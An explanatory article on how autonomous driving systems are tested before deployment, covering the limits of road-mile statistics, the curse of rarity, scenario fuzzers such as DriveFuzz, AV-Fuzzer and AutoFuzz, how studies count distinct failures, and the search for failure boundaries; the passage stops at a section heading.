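# Scenario fuzzing and synthetic rare cases: how autonomous driving models are searched for failures before deployment

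## What is tested before a self-driving system is deployed, and why are road miles not enough?

A self-driving car's driving system is the complete chain from the sensors, through the software that interprets the road and picks a path, to the commands for steering and brakes. Developers test this system before letting it carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. They do some of the testing on closed tracks and public roads, but far more in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody and engineers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they want.

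Ordinary driving, even a great deal of it, turns up dangerous events very slowly, so developers use two simulator methods to search for failures. Scenario fuzzing repeatedly changes traffic situations and keeps the changes that bring the driving system closer to failure. Synthetic generation produces objects and signals too rare to collect on the road in useful numbers, such as a traffic light carried on the back of a truck.

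### The driving system and its limits

In the older, modular design, separate pieces of software find pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. A prediction module estimates where other road users will go next, a planner chooses a path and a controller follows it. Engineers can test each module separately and can usually trace a failure to one of them. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network turns sensor data into a path or steering commands. Training tunes the whole network at once, but when the car brakes for no visible reason, it is hard to find out why.

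Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a design between fully modular and pure end-to-end. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its early collection of specialised modules became unmaintainable at scale, so the company merged them into fewer, larger models. A separate safety layer checks every path they propose against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo criticises pure end-to-end designs, but in doing so it is defending its own product. The driving model is the learned part that plans the path or the controls. Testing it alone can report failures that the safety layer would have stopped. A test of the full system can miss weaknesses in the model because the safety layer corrects for them.

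A driving system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer designed it for. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) notes that current systems run reliably only in particular weather, on particular road types and in geofenced areas. Some domains are narrow. The BMW and Daimler systems that drive themselves but may hand control back to the driver run only in traffic jams. What needs testing depends on the ODD. A system that never drives in snow need not handle a snowstorm, but it must detect when snow starts to fall.

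### From a described situation to a test run

In a cut-in, a car in the next lane moves across, close in front of the ego vehicle, which is the vehicle that the driving system under test controls. A simulator cannot run a description in words, so engineers first turn it into a logical scenario, which gives each parameter a range of values. For example, the ego vehicle travels at 20 to 35 metres per second, the other car is up to 15 metres per second slower, and the gap between them is 5 to 60 metres. Fixing every value produces a concrete scenario, such as one where the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the other car at a steady 22 metres per second, with a gap of 20 metres.

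The gap in this concrete scenario closes at 8 metres per second. If the driving system takes one second to react, 12 metres remain, and the car must slow down at about 2.7 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, which is ordinary braking. If the gap starts at 10 metres instead, only 2 metres remain after that second, and the car would have to slow down at 16 metres per second squared, well beyond what tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. The informative runs of a logical scenario therefore lie between those that any competent driver would survive and those where no driver could avoid a collision by braking.

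Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. Three parameters with ten values each make 1,000 runs. Adding the other car's sideways speed, road grip, rain, the sun's angle and a few details about the traffic behind brings the total to ten parameters and ten billion runs. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives the general rule that a grid needs on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations to approximate a reasonably smooth function of d variables to within an error ε. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

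### Simulators, loops and oracles

Log replay takes the fewest resources of any kind of simulation. A test car records a real event, such as another car cutting in, and engineers later feed the recording to a new version of the software to see what it would have done. Game-engine simulation builds the scene from scratch out of 3D models and simulated physics. Researchers most often use CARLA, an open-source simulator that runs on the Unreal Engine. It gives control over every parameter, but its images do not quite look like camera footage. Neural simulation learns the appearance of a scene from recorded sensor data, then renders what the cameras would have picked up from positions the recording car never occupied. Its most ambitious form, the world model, generates future sensor data in response to the ego vehicle's actions.

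Tests also differ in whether the driving system's actions affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, they don't. Suppose the human driver in the recording braked hard for the cut-in and the software plans to brake gently. The test can score the difference, but the next frame still shows the result of hard braking, so the software never has to deal with the shorter gap that gentle braking would have left. In a closed-loop test, the gap does shrink, and an early mistake can grow. Waymo considers plain replay insufficient because the surrounding traffic moves without reacting to the car.

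In a halfway version, the ego vehicle moves freely while the other cars keep to their recorded tracks. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it, and the simulator logs a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided. Full closed-loop testing avoids this only if the simulated drivers react as real ones do. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, warn that errors in simulated behaviour can make a driving system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

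Every test also needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. The simplest oracle for the cut-in checks only for a collision. It would pass a car that narrowly misses the other or stops dead on a motorway, so developers add limits on the time left before impact, harsh braking and breaches of traffic law. An oracle can also be a learned model, such as the AI "Critic" that Waymo uses to review millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation. Its criteria range from safety and legality to braking comfort. The choice of oracle determines what a search will find. If collisions are the only criterion, the search will report the impossible 10-metre cut-in as a failure of the driving system and ignore the near miss at 12 metres.

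### What a clean driving record proves

Developers could instead drive the system on real roads and count what goes wrong. This can work for minor crashes, but deaths are so rare that measuring their rate would take an impractical number of miles.

If each mile carries the same independent chance λ of a fatal event, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)^n, which for small λ is almost exactly e^(−λn). A record of n miles without a fatal event is evidence against any λ large enough to make such a run unlikely, which usually means a chance below 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At that confidence level, a million miles without a fatal event support only the claim that the rate is below about three per million miles.

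The rule can be rearranged to give the distance a test needs, n = 3/λ. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the same formula to ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken, for instance because the software misjudges a scene. In the standard, the required distance is −ln(α) divided by the highest acceptable rate, where α is the accepted risk of passing a system that is too dangerous.

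*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to American roads, where the death rate with human drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driving system is no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

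The figure has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency, puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, or 294 million miles, but the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than over the full year, so 272 million is the fairer number. The result depends more on which state is used as the benchmark than on the year. NHTSA estimates 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles for Rhode Island in 2025 and 1.59 for New Mexico, which give 637 million and 188 million miles respectively.

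| Benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2013 (used by Kalra and Paddock) | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| US, January to June 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Rhode Island, 2025 | 0.47 | 637 million |
| New Mexico, 2025 | 1.59 | 188 million |

These are the shortest tests because they assume that nobody dies. A test that allows one death needs about 431 million miles at the 2025 rate, and the developer must choose that version in advance. Betschinske and colleagues explain that a developer who sees a failure cannot simply extend the drive, because that would raise the chance of passing a bad system by luck. The developer may have to modify the system, which resets the mileage count to zero.

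Measuring the death rate takes even more driving than putting a ceiling on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. They find that injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles without any could in principle be enough to put a ceiling on their rates.

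One objection to the RAND calculation is that it ignores evidence of safety gathered before the road test. A contributor to a system safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every developer takes precautions that already justify some confidence in the vehicle, so the useful quantity is how much the driving adds to that confidence. This is right, and it can shorten the test. If the earlier evidence were worth as much as 200 million failure-free miles, another 72 million would complete the case. But most of the evidence would then have to come from simulation and analysis, and the same contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

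### Why Waymo's miles do not settle it

Waymo's safety page reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance the RAND formula requires, and Waymo also reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on comparable streets. But these figures do not show that road miles alone are enough.

The road data came too late to help a developer decide whether a system is ready for release. A company can collect hundreds of millions of driverless miles only by putting driverless cars among the public, and until the total is large enough, the public bears the risk that the test is supposed to limit. Waymo describes the road data as "retrospective validation" and judges readiness through its safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence.

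Waymo's miles also come from many different versions of its system. The rule of three assumes one fixed λ, but Waymo has changed its software, vehicles and cities over time, and each update may raise or lower the rate. Miles driven by last year's version are weak evidence about a fault introduced last week. Waymo drives over 4 million miles a week, so a single unchanged version would need about 68 weeks without a death to reach 272 million miles. Few developers would leave known faults unfixed for 16 months to finish a statistical test.

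The national death rate also includes rural highways at night, while Waymo's published comparison covers only city streets, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, from the French technology site Clubic. The article adds that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes as a separate category.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to count and hard to learn from. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. Safety-critical events are so scarce that most driving data contain very little information about them. This differs from the curse of dimensionality, because a problem with many variables can still offer plenty of useful examples. In the board game Go, for instance, every game ends in a win or a loss that a program can learn from, whereas almost every mile of driving passes without incident.

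Their mathematical argument concerns training. A neural network learns by following a gradient, which is the average, over many samples, of the direction in which each sample would move the network's parameters. Suppose a share p of the samples is safety-critical and the contributions of the ordinary samples cancel out on average. Setting those contributions to zero then leaves the expected gradient unchanged, while including them makes its variance at least 1/p times as large. If one sample in a million is critical, a developer who trains on all the samples needs about a million times as many for an equally precise gradient.

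The factor of 1/p rests on the assumption that a critical sample changes the network's parameters no more than an ordinary one does. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. Later, critical samples may well have a larger effect, which would reduce the penalty. Even so, the imbalance between ordinary and critical data in driving often exceeds a million to one, while the standard methods for unbalanced data can handle less than a thousand to one. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because they produce fewer of the critical events they could learn from.

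Discarding the ordinary data is difficult because someone has to decide which data are ordinary. Liu and Feng argue in the 2022 version of their paper that the critical set must include near misses as well as crashes, because the network has to learn both what worked and what failed. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly uneventful seconds before anyone does anything dangerous.

"Rare" can also mean rare in the network's training data. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an input that has almost no probability under the training data distribution, either because it contains an unfamiliar object or because the whole scene looks different, as in fog. By this definition, a foggy street stops being a corner case once the developer adds enough foggy streets to the training set, even if fog is rare in the city where the car will drive.

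Developers can look for more rare events in real traffic. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which flags moments when the software would have acted differently from the human driver, although they found no published details of how it works. Developers can also create rare events in a simulator. This can raise the share of critical cases from one in a million to whatever the engineer chooses, but the resulting data no longer show how often such events happen on the road.

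## How does a scenario fuzzer find failures?

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing. A fuzzer feeds a program thousands of slightly altered inputs and saves any that make it crash. A scenario fuzzer tests a driving system the same way, but its inputs are traffic situations and it saves those that lead to collisions or traffic violations. It is far slower, because each input needs a simulator run that can take minutes. Most research on scenario fuzzing is therefore about how best to choose the next scenario to run.

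The search begins with a seed, a concrete scenario that the driving system can usually handle. The fuzzer mutates the seed by changing one or more of its parameters and runs the result in the simulator, where the oracle checks it. If the driving system failed, the fuzzer saves the scenario. Otherwise it scores how close the run came to failure. It then mutates the scenarios that scored closest to failure and repeats the process until it reaches its limit on hours or simulator runs.

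### One generation by hand

In this example, the seed is the earlier cut-in with the 20-metre gap. The driving system again needs one second to react, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared until both cars travel at the same speed.

The fuzzer scores each run by its minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing, which gives the time until they collide if neither changes speed. When braking starts in the seed run, the gap is 12 metres and is closing at 8 metres per second. The time to collision is then 12/8 = 1.5 seconds, and it rises as the ego vehicle slows. The fuzzer next makes three mutants, changing one parameter in each.

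| Run | Ego vehicle (m/s) | Other car (m/s) | Starting gap (m) | Minimum time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 30 | 22 | 20 | 1.50 |
| Mutant A | 30 | 22 | 26 | 2.25 |
| Mutant B | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Mutant C | 28 | 22 | 20 | 2.33 |

Only mutant B is more dangerous than the seed. Its gap closes at 10 metres per second, so 10 metres remain when the braking starts. The ego vehicle needs 10²/(2 × 6) ≈ 8.3 of those metres to match the other car's speed, which leaves a gap of 1.7 metres.

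The fuzzer selects B and mutates it again. One new mutant shortens the starting gap to 18 metres. Now only 8 metres remain when the braking starts, but the ego vehicle still needs 8.3, so it hits the other car at 2 metres per second and the oracle reports a collision. Braking at 6.3 metres per second squared would have prevented it, so engineers can learn from this failure, unlike the impossible 10-metre cut-in.

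None of the first three mutants caused a crash, so a fuzzer with only a pass-or-fail oracle could not have ranked B above the others and would have kept choosing mutations at random. The score guides the search but also narrows it. If the fuzzer keeps only B, all its later scenarios will descend from a cut-in by a slow car.

### DriveFuzz

*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) ran this kind of loop on complete driving systems, from sensors to steering. It tested Autoware, an open-source system that car makers and universities use, and Behavior Agent, a simpler driver that comes with the CARLA simulator. DriveFuzz changes the traffic situation and records how the vehicle moves, so it needs no access to the driving software's internals.

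Each seed is a map with a mission, meaning a start point and a destination. Kim and colleagues drew 40 missions, eight each for city streets, highways, interchanges, intersections and roundabouts. All of them start in sunshine on an empty road, and the driving system completed each one in a trial run.

From then on, DriveFuzz keeps the mission fixed and makes the surroundings harder by adding a vehicle, a pedestrian or a "puddle" (an invisible patch of slippery road) in each cycle. It creates and runs several variants of the new scenario. If none causes a failure, the variant with the worst driving goes on to the next cycle. After a set number of cycles without a failure, DriveFuzz moves on to the next seed.

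The mutations alter the position, speed and path of the road users, the size and slipperiness of the puddles, and eight weather settings, including rain, fog and the height of the sun. Some of the added road users obey traffic law, some make scripted lane changes, some head straight for their destination regardless of what is in the way, and some never move.

To keep the tests fair, DriveFuzz starts all road users a few metres apart, so that no pedestrian appears right in front of a car, and caps their speed, for example at 20 miles per hour for vehicles and 6 for pedestrians. A fuzzer with these limits cannot create the motorway cut-in worked through above, where the other car travels at more than twice the vehicle cap.

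The oracle checks every frame of the simulation for three kinds of misbehaviour:

- a collision with anything;
- a traffic violation, which covers speeding, leaving the lane and running a red light;
- immobility, when the vehicle stands still for 60 seconds without a legitimate reason such as a traffic light.

A run that passes all three checks receives a driving-quality score:

score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c/d)

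Here d is the shortest distance to another road user during the run, and c is a weight that the tester sets. The other terms count frames of rough driving, such as hard braking. Braking is hard if the vehicle slows at 0.6 g or more, enough to stop from 60 miles per hour in under five seconds. If c is 1 and d is in metres, missing a pedestrian by half a metre changes the score by two points, as much as two frames of hard braking. The larger c is, the more the search favours near misses over rough driving.

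Conventional fuzzers usually rely on code coverage, favouring inputs that make the program execute new lines of code. Kim and colleagues found this of little use for driving software. The software runs the same loops over and over, so coverage soon stops rising, even if many driving situations remain untested.

Within a week, DriveFuzz found 34 bugs, 33 of them new: 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and 3 in CARLA itself. The developers had confirmed 10 of them by publication. Several came from simple logic errors. At the bottom of a steep hill, Autoware mistook the road ahead for an obstacle and stopped permanently. Behavior Agent checked for obstacles only in its own lane, so it drove into cars while turning at intersections. It also treated stop signs as red lights and waited for them to turn green.

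One Autoware bug shows why it helps to test the whole system. The perception software measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, which did no visible harm by itself. But the planner also ignored the car's width and length, so on a turn the corner of the bumper hit an obstacle that the sensors had correctly detected.

Four of the 30 driving-system bugs are more debatable. Neither system tries to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side or from behind, although the sensors detect it. Kim and colleagues class this as a missing feature. A developer might reply that the other driver caused the collision, and the dispute is about what the oracle should count as a failure.

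In a test of the score, DriveFuzz ran on Autoware for six hours at a time, three times with the score and three times without it. It found an average of 19 failures with the score and 10 without it. But the 19 failures all came from three bugs, and the seed had already exposed one of them. The experiment is good evidence that the score yields more failures per hour, but it remains unclear whether it also uncovers more bugs.

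### Breeding the manoeuvres of other cars

Two years before DriveFuzz, *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) searched a much smaller space more intensively. It varied only what the surrounding cars did, not the road or the weather. It tested Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu.

A scenario in AV-Fuzzer sets when each surrounding car speeds up, slows down or changes lane. New scenarios come from a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm swaps cars between two existing scenarios and changes single manoeuvres at random, and it is more likely to build on the more dangerous scenarios.

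The score, which Li and colleagues call the safety potential, is the distance the ego vehicle can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. A car that needs 45 metres to stop but has only 30 metres of clear road has a safety potential of −15 metres. AV-Fuzzer measures this four times a second and scores the run by the lowest value.

AV-Fuzzer adds two steps to help the search. When it finds a near miss, it pauses the breeding and tries close variants of that scenario. When the scores stop improving, it draws 1,000 random timetables and restarts from those least like the ones it has already tried.

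Li and colleagues ran AV-Fuzzer and two rival methods for 10 hours each on a freeway and 10 hours each on a city street. A run took 3.6 minutes on average, so each method had about 170 runs per road. AV-Fuzzer found 13 safety violations. Adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement-learning program learns to provoke failures, found 5, and random search found 1. With numbers this small, luck could explain part of AV-Fuzzer's lead over adaptive stress testing, but it probably doesn't explain the lead over random search.

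In one of the collisions, a car overtook Apollo at speed, cut in front of it and slowed down. Apollo detected the car early but did not predict the cut-in, and braked too late. Li and colleagues point to a similar accident in Fremont, California, where a Pony.ai test vehicle ran into a Tesla that had overtaken it and was merging into its lane.

This search is deep but narrow. Kim and colleagues concluded from AV-Fuzzer's source code that it would miss 26 of the 34 bugs that DriveFuzz exposed, because it moves only two other cars and registers only collisions between vehicles. It cannot test a slippery road or detect that the car ignored a stop sign.

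### Learning from earlier runs

Many of the scenarios a fuzzer generates are a waste of time because they are impossible or nothing will go wrong in them. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) presents AutoFuzz, a fuzzer that is designed to remove both kinds before they reach the simulator.

AutoFuzz avoids impossible scenarios with a grammar, a set of rules taken from the simulator's programming interface. The grammar lists every element a scene can contain and the values each may take. Testers can add constraints, such as limiting one car to half the speed of another. AutoFuzz generates only scenes that satisfy the grammar and these constraints.

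To avoid uneventful scenarios, AutoFuzz trains a small neural network after each generation, using all the runs so far, to predict whether a scenario will produce a new violation. It uses these predictions to rank the next batch of candidates and keeps only the top ones. For the weaker candidates among those, AutoFuzz calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's prediction, then shifts the parameters in the direction that makes a violation more likely. If a shift breaks one of the rules, AutoFuzz moves the scenario back to a nearby one that follows them.

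It can be hard to guess which conditions will cause a failure. In one example, the ego vehicle follows another car into a right turn while a pedestrian crosses the road. If the car in front starts at 3 metres per second, it hides the pedestrian for too long and the ego vehicle hits her. The ego vehicle avoids her at 4 metres per second because it sees her sooner, and at 2 because it is moving slowly enough to stop. A search that assumed faster traffic was always more dangerous would miss this collision. Boundary search looks directly for such edges between success and failure.

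Zhong and colleagues compared AutoFuzz with AV-Fuzzer and three other evolutionary searches in CARLA. Each method had 1,200 simulations, and all but AV-Fuzzer used the first 500 to collect seeds. The team ran every comparison six times. In each of four logical scenarios, AutoFuzz found 10% to 39% more distinct violations than the best rival. It also beat a version of itself that picked candidates at random. When the team tested Apollo in a different simulator with a budget of 240 runs, AutoFuzz found 76 distinct collisions on average, compared with 51 for the best rival and 16 for AV-Fuzzer.

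*Dance of the ADS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ScenarioFuzz, a later fuzzer that uses the map instead of random placement. It divides the road network into intersections and other sections, works out the paths vehicles can follow there, and builds scenarios from those paths. A neural network then picks the most promising scenarios to simulate. Wang and colleagues report that ScenarioFuzz took 60.3% less time on average than other methods and found about twice as many failures per unit of time. It exposed 58 bugs in six driving systems.

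Yang, Zhou and Chen (2024) argue in *SimADFuzz* that scoring a run by a single minimum or count discards too much information. If a car passes one vehicle at 5 metres and another at 7 metres a moment later, the minimum distance is 5 metres and the second encounter does not affect the score. *SimADFuzz* instead gives the whole sequence of positions, speeds and headings to a neural network, which estimates how likely a violation is. The fuzzer also replaces cars that stand still or keep driving away from the ego vehicle.

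In three hours of testing InterFuser, a driving system that had come second in CARLA's public ranking, the full version of SimADFuzz found 24 distinct violations, while a version with random selection and random mutation found 14. In a six-hour comparison, SimADFuzz found 35, against 26 for TM-Fuzzer, 18 for DriveFuzz and 3 for AV-Fuzzer, but Yang and colleagues had first trained its predictors on 1,000 short simulations, which the other fuzzers did not need. This training work would probably cancel the advantage in a single six-hour campaign, though a developer who tests many versions of one system can spread it across them.

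A predictor trained on past failures also tends to rank similar scenarios highly. It may therefore give a low rank to a scenario that would expose a driving-system fault no earlier run has triggered. A tester can reduce this risk by simulating some random scenarios regardless of the prediction.

### Reusing the runs that passed

DriveFuzz changes a scenario only at the start. If a near miss happens three minutes into a drive, the fuzzer has to simulate those three minutes again for every variant, and a change at the start may prevent the near miss.

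*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that avoids this. Foresee takes a run without a failure and looks for road users that came close to the ego vehicle or crossed its path. For those that came close without crossing, it also checks whether a small error in the ego vehicle's speed or direction would have brought them dangerously close. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts a short clip around each of the riskiest. Then it varies each clip, for example by replacing the nearest car with a faster model or changing its steering, and simulates only the altered clip.

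In CARLA, Foresee exposed 129% more failures than a version that chose the moments at random, and found them about 2.5 times as fast. It exposed 38% more failures than SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor, and was 1.4 times as fast. Running Foresee after DriveFuzz raised the number of failures found by up to 94%. Foresee complements DriveFuzz because DriveFuzz leaves behind hundreds of passing runs, some of which nearly failed. Foresee looks only for collisions, so it doesn't detect cars running stop signs or red lights.

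### Conflicts before collisions

Scoring scenarios by how close they come to a crash tends to make the search find the same type of crash repeatedly. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plotted the collisions that AV-Fuzzer found over 100 consecutive runs, and most were of a single type. The genetic algorithm kept breeding from the same few dangerous scenarios rather than from ones that were hazardous in other ways but not yet close to a collision.

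They therefore search in two stages, starting with conflicts, which they define as two vehicles reaching the same place within 3 seconds of each other. Suppose the ego vehicle will reach a crossing in 13.5 seconds, and another car is 90 metres from the crossing, travelling at 10 metres per second. The other car arrives after 9 seconds, 4.5 seconds before the ego vehicle, so there is no conflict. If the fuzzer slows the other car to 9 metres per second, the gap shrinks to 3.5 seconds. At 8 metres per second, the gap is 2.25 seconds, which is a conflict.

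The first stage evolves scenarios to contain as many conflicts as possible. The second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions, for instance by making the car in front brake just before the ego vehicle arrives. Because one scenario may contain a merging car, a crossing car and a braking car, the second stage can find different kinds of collision starting from the same scenario.

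Chen and colleagues compared their method with two other fuzzers, AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, on Apollo, with 1,600 simulations each and three repetitions. On average, their method caused 310 collisions and AV-Fuzzer 302, but theirs belonged to 11 types and AV-Fuzzer's to only 5. MOSAT found 9 types among 266 collisions and reached its first collision soonest, after 7 simulations, compared with 12 and 13 for the other two.

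The conflict stage and the way the method chose mutations both contributed to its gain. Without the conflict stage, the method found 7 types of failure. When it also chose mutations at random, it found only 4, fewer than AV-Fuzzer did.

### Language models in the loop

A fuzzer needs starting scenarios, and language models can write them. Legend uses a language model to turn accident reports into logical scenarios, then searches those for failures. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own conflict search on a full city map. Legend found its first collision after 11 runs, while the conflict search, which started from random traffic, needed 20. Over 1,600 runs, however, the conflict search found 178 collisions of 13 types, while Legend found 110 collisions of 11 types. Accident reports seem to give the search a better start, but one limited by the accidents in the collection. Chen and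 colleagues expect that Legend would do better with more varied reports.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model inside the search loop to fill in a scenario template with traffic, the ego vehicle's starting state and a visual condition such as fog or night. The simulator runs each scenario twice, once with perfect perception and once with perception errors that represent the visual condition. One program compares the two runs, and another uses the results to decide which scenarios to develop further.

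On a simulated highway, the full system produced 52 failures per 100 scenarios. Without coordination between its parts it produced 14, and the language model's component alone produced 12. On a roundabout, the full system did slightly worse than the uncoordinated version, with 52 failures per 100 scenarios against 58. Each version ran for only 50 rounds, so the roundabout difference is about three scenarios.

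All three versions used the same language model, so the experiment measures the value of coordination and cannot show whether a language model beats ordinary mutation. The test was also easy, because the simulator, HighwayEnv, has no cameras or other sensors, and a fixed set of rules drove the ego vehicle. Gu and colleagues describe the system as work in progress.

### How many faults lie behind the failures?

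After their first comparison, Li and colleagues extended AV-Fuzzer's run from 20 to 200 hours, and the number of violations rose from 13 to 59. All 59 were variants of five types, which the fuzzer had already found within the first 20 hours.

Fuzzing studies therefore try to count distinct failures, but each uses its own definition.

| Fuzzer | Driving system | Budget | Result | What makes two failures distinct |
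|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | Apollo 3.5 | 200 hours | 59 violations, 5 types | Vehicle movements and probable design fault |
| AutoFuzz | Apollo 6.0 | 240 simulations | 76 collisions | A set share of the scenario's parameters differs |
| DriveFuzz | Autoware, Behavior Agent | One week | 33 new bugs, 3 in the simulator | Root cause, traced by hand |
| SimADFuzz | InterFuser | 6 hours | 35 violations | Time or place of the violation |
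| Conflict search | Apollo 7.0 | 1,600 simulations | 310 collisions, 11 types | Vehicle movements and actions |

AutoFuzz's parameter-based definition treats two violations as distinct if enough of their parameters differ by a large enough margin. This stops a fuzzer from counting the same crash twice just because a parked car changed color. For a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, all of the violations AutoFuzz found were distinct, compared with 42%, 22% and 10% for three competing methods. AutoFuzz was bound to do well on this measure because it filters out near-duplicates during the search.

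The thresholds are also arbitrary. When Zhong and colleagues doubled one of the two, AutoFuzz's count over 300 simulations dropped from 169 to 35. When they instead raised the other by 50%, the count dropped to zero because the fuzzer could no longer generate a scenario different enough to try.

How distinct violations are defined can even change which fuzzer ranks first. For SimADFuzz, Yang and colleagues counted violations as distinct if they happened more than 10 seconds or 30 metres apart. AV-Fuzzer never changes the ego vehicle's route, and in their test it covered only 3% of the map, against 61% for SimADFuzz. A single route has few places for a new violation, so AV-Fuzzer's score of 3 is weak evidence of how well it searches. Of the 35 violations that SimADFuzz found, only 4 were collisions, while 20 were lane violations and 11 were cases of the car getting stuck.

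Engineers need to know how many separate faults there are, but they can't determine this from parameters or places. In two of the Apollo collisions that AutoFuzz found, the ego vehicle was turning left at the same junction. In one, it detected a pedestrian too late and hit her. In the other, it tracked an oncoming truck well but planned its speed badly and hit the truck. The two collisions look alike but need different repairs. A single fault can also cause different kinds of failure. Behavior Agent cannot plan a new route after missing a turn, and Kim and colleagues traced both collisions and lane violations to this fault.

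Grouping failures by the vehicles' paths is a reasonable compromise, and a computer can do it. Wang and colleagues sorted the crashes from ScenarioFuzz into 54 categories this way. But someone still has to find the cause. Kim and colleagues replayed each recorded failure and checked, in order, whether the sensors read the scene accurately, the perception software interpreted it correctly, the planner found a feasible path, and the controls followed it. In three cases, they found that the driving system had worked correctly and CARLA was at fault.

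Developers can use the failures as training data for a learned driving model, which may have no faulty line of code to find. Zhong and colleagues took 100 failed scenarios from each of four logical scenarios and had a rule-based driver, which has direct access to the positions of all road users, attempt them. They then retrained a camera-based driving model on the runs that the rule-based driver completed. Of 100 other scenarios that the model had previously failed, it now passed between 75 and 100, depending on the logical scenario. Near-duplicate failures are less of a problem in training, since a network learns from many variations of the same mistake. But the test scenarios closely resembled the training ones, so the result does not show that the model drives better in other situations.

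Developers also have to keep these tools working as the driving software and simulators change. Li and colleagues note that Baidu updated Apollo every week, which leaves time for a 20-hour search between versions but not for much manual diagnosis. The developer of LGSVL, the simulator AV-Fuzzer relies on, stopped maintaining it in 2022, which is partly why Yang and colleagues chose CARLA. Chen and colleagues still used LGSVL in 2026, with an older version of Apollo, to keep their results comparable with those of earlier fuzzers.

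## How is the boundary between success and failure located?

A fuzzing campaign ends with a list of scenarios in which the driving system failed, but the list doesn't show the range of conditions under which each failure occurs. If a car hits a pedestrian who steps out 11 metres ahead, engineers need to know whether it would also have hit her at 13 metres, or at 30. Boundary search looks for the parameter values at which the outcome changes.

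### One crash and the region around it

The usual starting point is a performance function, f(x), which maps the parameter values x of a concrete scenario to a number that is positive if the run succeeds and zero or negative if it fails. The failure region is the set of all x for which f(x) ≤ 0, and the failure boundary is the edge of that set.

For the cut-in from the previous section, with its one-second reaction and braking at 6 metres per second squared, f follows from simple arithmetic. If the gap closes at v metres per second, the car loses v metres before it brakes and another v²/12 metres while it slows to the other car's speed. From a starting gap of g metres, the distance left over is

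f(v, g) = g − v − v²/12

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, f reaches zero at a gap of 18.3 metres, so the collision at 18 metres was only about 33 centimetres inside the failure region. For closing speeds up to 15 metres per second and gaps from 5 to 60 metres, the failure region covers about 17% of the combinations.

The collision alone is not enough to locate the boundary. A much worse system that took three seconds to react would also crash at a gap of 18 metres, but it would fail at every gap up to 38.3 metres. Finding more crashes nearby would not locate the boundary either, because only a run that passes can show where the failure region ends.

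The same scenario often ends in a crash on one run but not on the next, because of sensor noise or chance events in the simulator. Each scenario therefore has a probability of failure p(x), where x is its parameter values, and the boundary is the set of values at which p(x) reaches a stated level. Researchers often choose one half, which takes the fewest runs to locate. But no developer would accept a car that crashes in half its runs, so the limit for safe operation lies some way outside that boundary, where p(x) is lower.

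### Bisection and its limits

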